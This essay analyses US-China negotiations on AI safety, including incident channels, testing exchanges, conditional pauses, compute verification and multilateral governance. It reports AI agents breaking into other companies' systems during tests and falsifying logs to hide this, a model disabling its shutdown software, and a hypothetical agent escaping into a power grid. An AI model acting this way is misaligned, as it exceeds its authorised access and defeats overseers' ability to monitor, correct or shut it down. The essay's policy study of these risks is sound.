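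It is unclear whether the November round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as November 27, and Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on November 24, still expected it that month. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session, or Washington may count the leaders' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

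The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. The public evidence that Xi agreed to all of this is what American officials said afterward, though he may well have done so.

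The G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15 is the next opportunity to put an agreement in writing. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend. According to Sky News Arabia, it would be their fourth meeting of the year, less than a month before the two countries' trade truce expires on January 10.

### Warnings about accidents

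An incident channel is an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents. It could help the victim contain the damage and could keep the victim's government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it wouldn't prevent the accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

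Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and enters the control system of a Chinese power company. For a warning to help, several things have to happen:

1. The power company notices commands that its staff didn't send. It can see which servers they came from, perhaps rented machines in three countries, but not who is behind them.
2. The American company discovers the escape and works out where its agent went.
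3. The company tells the American government.
4. American officials decide that the event is serious enough to report.
5. They send a message to a Chinese office that can act on it.
6. That office gives the technical details to the power company, tells China's leaders and military that the intrusion was probably an accident, and replies with what it needs to know.

In the September agreement, Washington and Beijing promise a line for the fifth step but do not settle how the others would work. The second step can be slow. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until four days after the victim had made it public. The agents had also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A developer's first account of an accident could therefore be wrong even if everyone at the company is honest.

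No general federal rule requires the third step, and companies that report under New York's law report to the state, which doesn't run the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before agreeing on when to notify each other.

At the fourth step, the officials need a definition of an incident. Triolo suggests that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent has read the power company's files but changed nothing, the intrusion meets Triolo's definition but not Chan's. Under Bessent's wording, a threat to national security, it might or might not count. An American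 official using the narrower definition would send no warning, while Chinese investigators would find a foreign intruder in the power grid.

The public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Bessent and He are trade negotiators, so if a message reaches He's office on a Sunday night, somebody there has to know which engineers to wake and have permission to wake them. A staffed technical office on each side would be better, and Triolo suggests using the existing AI safety institutes.

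Chinese negotiators seem to want these gaps filled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the November talks should define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report one. These proposals are more detailed than anything in the September texts, but the account is unofficial and its proposals don't commit Beijing.

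### When to believe a warning

A government that has launched a real cyberattack could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would send a warning calling it an accident after 80 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks, a warning raises the probability of an accident from 50 percent to 80. If Washington would send the same warning after 80 percent of attacks, the probability stays at 50 percent.

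An early warning with enough detail to shut the agent out is much more believable than a denial after the victim has complained. A spy agency wouldn't reveal an operation that its target hadn't noticed, or hand over the addresses and stolen passwords it was using.

If the channel works, the absence of a warning is also evidence against an accident. With the same numbers, it lowers the probability of an accident to 20 percent. If an American company then hides an escape, or takes a week to notice it, Chinese officials could end up more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. This is probably the best reason to settle domestic reporting duties before relying on the channel.

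Both governments would also have to disclose sensitive information. A warning may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a reply may reveal where a power grid is weak. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

### The hotline and the navies

News reports often compare the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The US and Soviet governments set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages took hours to transmit, decode and translate. It was a teletype link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time to think and made mistranslation less likely. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

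During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders why American planes were heading toward the fighting. Washington and Beijing could use an AI incident channel in the same way, to explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusions. This could be harder if the event involved a company's AI agent, because an American president might not know about the agent, whereas Johnson knew where his planes were.

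The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing one another and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges, and required them to signal their intentions. It set no minimum distance between ships and did not limit either country's fleet. The two navies met every year to review incidents, and serious ones became less common. The agreement remained in force through some very bad years in US-Soviet relations.

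For AI, the annual review may be the most useful part to copy. Officials who had discussed ten minor escapes would have a shared idea of what an incident was before a major one happened. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests joint or parallel exercises in which officials practice responding to invented accidents, according to AI Safety in China. The naval comparison fails on identification, because an escaped agent may have no equivalent of a destroyer's flag, its captain or the navy that can discipline him.

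China and the United States already have crisis lines, but these haven't always helped. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary. The equipment worked in both cases, but nobody was willing to answer. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay from a California security institute, states the remedy in its title.

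Military contacts have recently improved. One working group met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

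### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could make accidents rarer, unlike a warning. A Chinese developer that has never tested for loss of control could start with methods that already work, so testing would take less work. Neither government would need inspectors, because each could test the other's methods on its own models.

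The exchange could achieve little if each side shared only what it had already published. It could also pass on capability, and how much depends on what they share.

| What one side shares | What the other could gain besides safety |
|---|---|
| A list of dangers and thresholds | Almost nothing |
| A procedure for testing whether a model resists shutdown | Very little |
| Techniques for getting a model to perform at its best | Better products, since the same techniques help customers |
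| Hacking tasks that a computer can grade | Training material for a better hacker |
| Working attacks or details of dangerous biology | The danger itself |

The hacking tasks are a problem because any large set of automatically scored tasks can be used to train models as well as test them. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the results and reinforcing whatever worked. The two governments could share the design of the test and each build their own tasks, but their scores would then be harder to compare.

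Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown are better candidates. Fangcun AI found that a DeepSeek model often disabled its shutdown software, and anyone who learned the testing method could use it to find a defect but for little else. A developer could still misuse such a test by training a model to pass it without making the model safer, so each side should keep some versions unpublished.

There is a nuclear precedent for sharing the idea of a safeguard without sharing its design. In the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without a code. They hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

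### Narrow prohibitions

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a narrow prohibition that probably changed little in the short run, since neither government was likely to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the statement to Britain, France and Russia and adding more detailed red lines. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Without a total ban, red lines would have to separate, for example, software that sorts radar signals from software that recommends a launch.

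Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in at least two very different ways. In one version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Only the first version would forbid an officer from launching a thousand drones that then choose their own targets. The second would forbid very little, because governments don't usually start major operations without any human deciding to.

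Both "involved" and "major" would need definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision but can do little to prevent a mistake.

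Checking compliance is harder still, because a weapon that requires human approval may look identical to one that doesn't. A software update could remove the approval step overnight. Inspectors could review procedures or watch exercises, but neither military would show a rival the code that controls its weapons. An unverified ban can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for nearly two decades.

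A ban works better when violations are public. Suppose both governments prohibited companies from publishing the weights of any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a pathogen. A company that wants users would have little reason to publish weights secretly, so the other government could download any new model and test it that day. The two governments would still have to agree on the test, and they couldn't undo a violation, but they would know about it and could punish the developer. Unlike a rule about military decisions, this ban would also directly limit the spread of one dangerous practice to the rest of the world.

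### Pauses that depend on the other side

Limits on training are the most ambitious kind of agreement. Before the September summit, the heads of the largest American AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful models, according to LB.ua. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests. But the weakened pledges showed that none of these companies wants to stop for long while its rivals continue.

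A conditional pause would bind each developer only while the others comply. It might, for example, cap the size of training runs or stop companies from letting AI improve itself until they could show they controlled it. Its weakness is that each side has to know whether the others have really stopped.

A joint pause can last without perfect detection. Suppose each country values a joint pause at 10 and a continued race at 4. A country that secretly keeps training gets 12 if the other doesn't notice in time. If the other does notice, it resumes training and both are back at 4. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 12(1 − q) + 4q on average. That is less than 10 whenever q is above 25 percent, so inspectors who would catch one cheat in three could keep this pause going.

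| Value of cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 50 | 87% |

The last row describes someone who thinks a few months' lead could be decisive. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins," and a government that believes this needs very good inspectors before it can trust a pause. Inspectors also have to visit often, because a training run of 10^26 operations takes about three months on 30,000 H100 chips and could finish before a yearly visit.

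The United States could take a first step without China. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a two-month pause by all American developers would still leave the United States about four months ahead, provided that Chinese developers didn't speed up by copying American models. American law could bind every company that a pause this short would need to cover, but a longer pause would need Beijing's cooperation.

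### What inspectors could find out

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement rather than taking its word for it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles without inspectors on the ground, because each could count the other's silos from space. Satellites can also detect large data centers. With cooling and other equipment, 30,000 H100 chips draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, and a site that size needs power lines and cooling plants that are visible from space. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

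| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and customs records | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips, or what any chip is doing |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centers are | What they compute |
| Inspection of chip records | Whether declared chips took part in a large training run | Anything about undeclared chips |
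| Outside tests of a released model | Many of its abilities and weaknesses | Models that a company keeps to itself |

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to learn more by inspecting the chips. Each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, a short code that changes if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would have to show which training run produced each fingerprint, and repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to prove it. In principle, the inspectors could confirm the size of the run without taking the model away.

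Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a company declares 500,000 chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 6 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 50 chips at random, the chance that at least one was used in that run is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 percent.

That works only for chips the inspectors know about. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for more than 40 such runs at once. An agreement would probably have to begin with each country declaring its chips, perhaps with an amnesty for smuggled ones, and American officials would find that hard to accept.

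Distrust of the hardware is another obstacle. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. They would be unlikely to welcome American chips that kept records for inspectors, and American inspectors would have the same doubts about records from a Huawei chip. Engineers from both countries might be able to build a separate recording device and check it together, but no two governments have yet used anything like this to verify an AI agreement.

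Even accurate records can't fully verify that a company is complying with an agreement. When a model learns by attempting tasks, most of the computing resembles ordinary use. Better methods also let a company reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cap on compute permits more dangerous models every year. Nobody can prove that no extra copy of a model exists. Verification is therefore most promising for limits on very large training runs, and much less so for limits on small models or on what a company does with a model it already has.

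### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump has repeatedly resisted limits on AI. In May he said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" while the United States and China were competing. According to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under human control’*, he wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. VOA reports that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

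This objection is strong against a pause but weak against an incident channel. The United States would give up no chips, models or time by telling Beijing that an agent has escaped, and very little by sharing a shutdown test. Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

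Trump's language had softened by November, when he spoke of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations." He also ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." That condition might exclude a two-month pause, but surely not a reporting rule.

### Beijing's suspicion of containment

Many in China suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold the country back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept a passive role in rules that the United States had written alone, according to AI Safety in China. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. American officials have given some grounds for this suspicion. On the same day Bessent praised the military understanding, he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

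Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on December 1 that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China." A denial proves little, but the terms of an agreement can provide better evidence of intent. Cai's own conditions are reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to other countries. An incident channel easily meets the first two, since each side must give the other the same warning and neither has to change its industry. A cap on compute is harder to make fair. Capping each country at its present number of chips would lock in an American advantage of about seven to one.

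Despite the suspicion, Chinese experts have proposed details, and those linked to state media asked for deadlines and consequences. Beijing might not accept these terms, but the proposals suggest that China doesn't see every safety agreement as a trap.

### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rules also cover data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported that on December 1 China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development.

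The meeting went ahead despite the rules, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety there. China had raised the same complaint in Geneva in 2024, yet it accepted the nuclear statement six months later. So chip controls haven't made modest agreements impossible. It isn't known whether they delayed the November dialogue. They could delay future talks, because the same two officials handle AI safety and trade, and either government could hold up one to gain something in the other. Moving the incident channel to a technical office would partly protect it.

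The conflict is greater for a pause, because controls both help and hinder it. They lengthen the American lead and reduce the number of chips that China could use in secret, which makes a short American pause less risky. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle and hide chips, and inspectors can't sample hidden chips. Rented computing power is easier to monitor than almost any other kind, because the data center's owner knows who the customer is and how many chips they are using. If the new rules push Chinese developers out of rented data centers and onto smuggled or domestic chips at home, American officials will know less about what they are training.

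## What other countries and international bodies can do

Most countries have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. They build few frontier models, but they have things developers want, including customers, public contracts, trusted test results and chipmaking machinery.

### Market rules and the Brussels effect

A government can set conditions that foreign companies must meet before they sell to its residents. If the market is large, the companies may find it easiest to follow the same rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside Europe, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

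The *de facto* effect depends largely on what it costs to keep two versions of a product. Suppose it would cost a developer €30 million a year to extend a European rule to the rest of the world. If a separate European version costs €50 million a year, the developer saves money by following the rule everywhere. If it can comply by switching on a feature for European users at a cost of €1 million, it saves money by following the rule only in Europe.

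Rules about how a company builds and tests a model should spread further than rules about what users see. A developer that has repaired a dangerous model for the European market will probably sell the repaired model in Kenya too, but it can easily show a warning label only to Europeans. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms have responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. A developer can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024.

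The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from weapons, hacking and loss of control. Developers who publish their model's weights aren't exempt, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

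Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that accepted the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer models in the EU.

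Chinese developers also didn't sign a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests that they stay out of such codes partly because committing to the European market could conflict with limits Beijing is considering on sending advanced model weights abroad. Zhang adds that staying out makes compliance more expensive and gives up influence over the rules.

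The European Commission began to use its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it questioned some developers about safety, security and outside testing, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes that the Commission now expects developers to have their paperwork ready. These requests aren't findings of wrongdoing, and it is too early to say whether they have led any developer to make a model safer.

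Enforcement has other weaknesses. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a description of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face as a murky case for enforcement. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

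The US government also objects to EU enforcement against American companies. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a digital law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price." A fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar reaction. Fining a Chinese developer might be easier politically, but the fine would be harder to collect if the company has no European office and releases its model weights for free.

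The evidence for a Brussels effect is mixed so far. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those that cite the EU AI Act are based outside the EU. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) quotes the foundation's conclusion that the effect is visible but "not yet broad-based." Even that may overstate the effect, because a company can cite the Act because it applies to its European sales, without changing what it sells elsewhere.

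Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that came closest. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and industry pressure weakened Brazil's. The paper *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act is more likely to influence others through cooperation and gradual learning, because it mostly prescribes procedures and nobody yet knows which rules work best. That seems true of the code of practice, which other regulators could borrow from without adopting the whole law.

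### Conditions on public purchases

A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys, which needs no new law and can take effect with the next contract. The EU offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI that cover risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other things, and a city council can attach them to a tender without writing its own. Australia went further in February 2025 and banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices.

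A single ministry is rarely an important customer for a frontier developer. If 20 governments each set different conditions, a supplier may ignore most of them, but a condition that appears in all 20 contracts is worth meeting. However, a contract binds only a company that wants to sell to governments. Anyone can download Qwen without signing a contract, and a developer with plenty of private customers can turn down public ones.

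### Independent testing

Britain set up AISI, the first national institute for testing frontier models, in November 2023. It tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers, and it can test open-weight models without permission. Its study of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with the American institute, shows how a country that builds few frontier models can still produce evidence that people in other countries use.

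Testing is also much cheaper than building models. Britain initially committed £100 million over two years, which is less than major private laboratories spend in a week, according to a Chatham House study of international cooperation on AI. But AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model and can't stop a release. A developer that dislikes its findings could withdraw access, which gives AISI some reason to be tactful.

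In November 2024 the institute joined an international network with counterparts from the United States, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The members compare methods and run joint exercises, including tests in languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. Testing in several languages matters because a model trained mostly in English may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The network also lets a small country contribute what it knows best without paying for a full institute.

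China is not a member, and the network has no power over its members. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science. The new name could make Chinese participation easier, since governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill even if they disagree about what level is acceptable. American members would still worry about sharing tests that could help a rival train better models.

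### Pooling money and computing power

Countries that can't afford a frontier laboratory alone could build one together. More than 30 European countries already share supercomputers through the EuroHPC partnership. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, but that is only about 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute. JUPITER could perform 10^26 operations in about four months if it did nothing else, but it also has to serve climate scientists, engineers and many others.

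A coalition could spend far more and still be behind. Its governments would have to agree on where to put the data center, who could use it and which requests the model should refuse. They would also probably buy American chips, so the US government could delay the project. A third frontier laboratory would not necessarily be careful, either. Mistral, which is independent of both powers, had the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's index.

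Pooled compute is better suited to smaller jobs. Testers need to run a frontier model many times and fine-tune it as an attacker would, which takes far fewer chips than training one. A shared machine could also keep a good open-weight model available to hospitals and public offices if a foreign provider cut them off. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute in poorer countries.

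### Control of chip-making supplies

A few third countries control chip-making equipment that neither power can easily replace. The Netherlands decides whether ASML may export its most advanced lithography machines and has never let the company ship them to China. Japan restricts exports of other chip-making equipment. Asia Society reports that Chinese contacts at this summer's AI conference in Shanghai thought a usable domestic version of ASML's best machines was about five years away, so the Netherlands should keep its leverage for a while.

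The Dutch government would have trouble using this power to make AI safer. Refusing to export a machine affects only the chips a factory would make months or years later, so it can't stop a developer who is about to publish dangerous weights. It also affects every company that uses the chips, including the careful ones. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they go. The Netherlands has used its controls in line with American policy, and using them against American developers would be a far more hostile act toward an ally it depends on.

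The countries that supply equipment to chip factories could jointly require, as a condition of sale, that new AI chips keep the records inspectors would need to verify a limit on training. This might work better than a ban. It would support an agreement between the United States and China, but the supplier countries couldn't easily impose one.

### The UN, the summits and China's new organization

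Several international bodies now deal with AI, and none of them can order a developer to do anything.

| Body | Members | Powers | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence in a yearly report | Voted against appointing it |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discussion | Opposes global governance of AI |
| AI summits | Differs from summit to summit | Voluntary declarations and pledges | Signed some declarations, refused one |
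| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Training, cooperation, proposals for standards | Not a member |

The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Like the UN's climate panel, it assesses research without telling governments which policy to choose. A shared account of the risks could help the many governments that can't evaluate companies' claims themselves. But the panel relies mostly on public research and what developers choose to disclose, so it would have learned little about OpenAI's agents before the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

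The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Asia Society notes that most non-government groups that submitted comments ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own skills and infrastructure. More than 20 countries nominated centers for a training network. The network is probably a good guide to what the UN can deliver soon, because most governments want more AI than they have.

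The AI summits have included companies as well as governments. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among them, but the Future of Life Institute found two years later that neither had published one. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. China signed the final declaration in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to. All three endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in 2026.

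China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the organization as part of China's effort to set global rules, helped by cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released the day WAICO was founded.

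It is still unclear whether WAICO will compete with the UN. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, thinks China intends it as a rival source of standards, but finds that WAICO's plans for training and access to data and compute closely match Guterres' proposed fund. He recommends that other countries take part in its technical work. This seems sensible for testing standards, where outsiders can check the method.

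Some third countries want a body with more authority. On September 21, the leaders of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and talks on an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Two of the signatories, Kazakhstan and South Africa, also belong to WAICO. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

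At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he also said AI's harmful elements needed careful management. Xi had asked for shared global rules in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chatham House argues that Beijing could not accept inspectors with access to confidential weights and training methods, even though China sounds more favorable to global rules. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety tests, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard is compatible with refusing those inspectors if outsiders test only finished models.

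### Do consensus bodies settle for too little?

Chatham House warns that UN negotiations risk producing only the minimum that every government will accept. Suppose five governments would require 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days of testing before a release. If all five must agree, the rule will be 10 days. The three strictest could form their own group and require 30 days, and any developer selling in those countries would have to comply.

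The United States can refuse any limits the UN writes for frontier models, which is a strong objection to using the UN for that purpose. The objection is weaker for other tasks, such as creating a common form for reporting accidents, which is useful even if governments disagree about what to do afterwards. A weak global rule also does no harm if countries remain free to set stricter ones. It becomes harmful when companies use it as an excuse to do no more, or when a trade agreement prevents countries from going further.

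*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favors many linked forums over one central body. Different groups can try different approaches, and work can continue in one forum when it stalls in another. A testing network, for example, kept going while the United States was rejecting global governance. The drawback is that a developer or government can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and nobody is clearly responsible for a danger outside every forum's remit.

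Decisions made by consensus can still be strong. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works by consensus and has imposed demanding standards on countries that had no vote. It began with a small group of governments that wanted strict rules and found a way to penalize others for ignoring them.

### Lessons from aviation, money laundering and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It has no power to ground planes, but other countries can respond to its findings by refusing to let them land. In 2015 its auditors found serious problems in Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and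 ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

An AI version would audit whether a government can supervise its developers, including during internal testing. Countries could then restrict hosted services from a place that failed the audit. The EU can already restrict a dangerous model, which is the nearest equivalent to refusing a plane permission to land. Open-weight models are harder to restrict because people can copy them from any site that still carries them.

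The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 countries in 1989, relies on public lists. It examines countries' controls on money laundering and puts countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list." Banks elsewhere then check transactions with those countries more carefully or avoid them. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Pakistan, listed in 2018, had to complete 34 steps before it got off the list in 2022.

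Testing institutes could publish a list of developers that skip basic precautions. The Future of Life Institute already grades developers unofficially, but a bad grade has few automatic consequences. Most companies have no legal duty to check a model's developer comparable to banks' duty to check their customers. Insurers could add pressure by charging more, and public buyers could do so by refusing contracts. The list would have to focus on missing precautions, because a detailed ranking of models by how readily they help with cyberattacks would show criminals which ones to use.

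The banking rules began in 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Other countries feared that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan joined, and in 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, adopted a standard that required capital equal to at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The standard had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually used it, partly because a bank that fell short looked unsafe to investors and foreign regulators.

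The United States and China could agree on one safety test for AI, much as the 1988 Basel Accord set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent for banks. Other countries could then require the test of anyone selling AI to them. But AI has no equivalent of that ratio. Even the ratio was a rough measure, and banks learned to meet it while taking more risk, which contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Developers could game a safety test in the same way.

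All three arrangements worked best when countries with large markets put pressure on countries with smaller ones. Thailand needed access to foreign airports, and Pakistan needed foreign banks. The largest economies can more easily ignore the rules. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version of its newer standards "materially non-compliant," but the EU kept many of the differences. In AI, the most important developers are in the two countries that others would find hardest to cut off. Third countries are therefore more likely to change the conduct of a single company that wants their business than the policy of either government.

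### A ministry chooses a model

A labor ministry in a medium-sized country might want an AI agent to read letters and prepare benefit claims. An American company could offer a hosted model for €6 million a year, while a local firm could offer to run a Chinese open-weight model for €0.4 million. This difference is realistic, since Zhang Ying cites two companies that cut their costs by 92 and 95 percent when they switched to DeepSeek.

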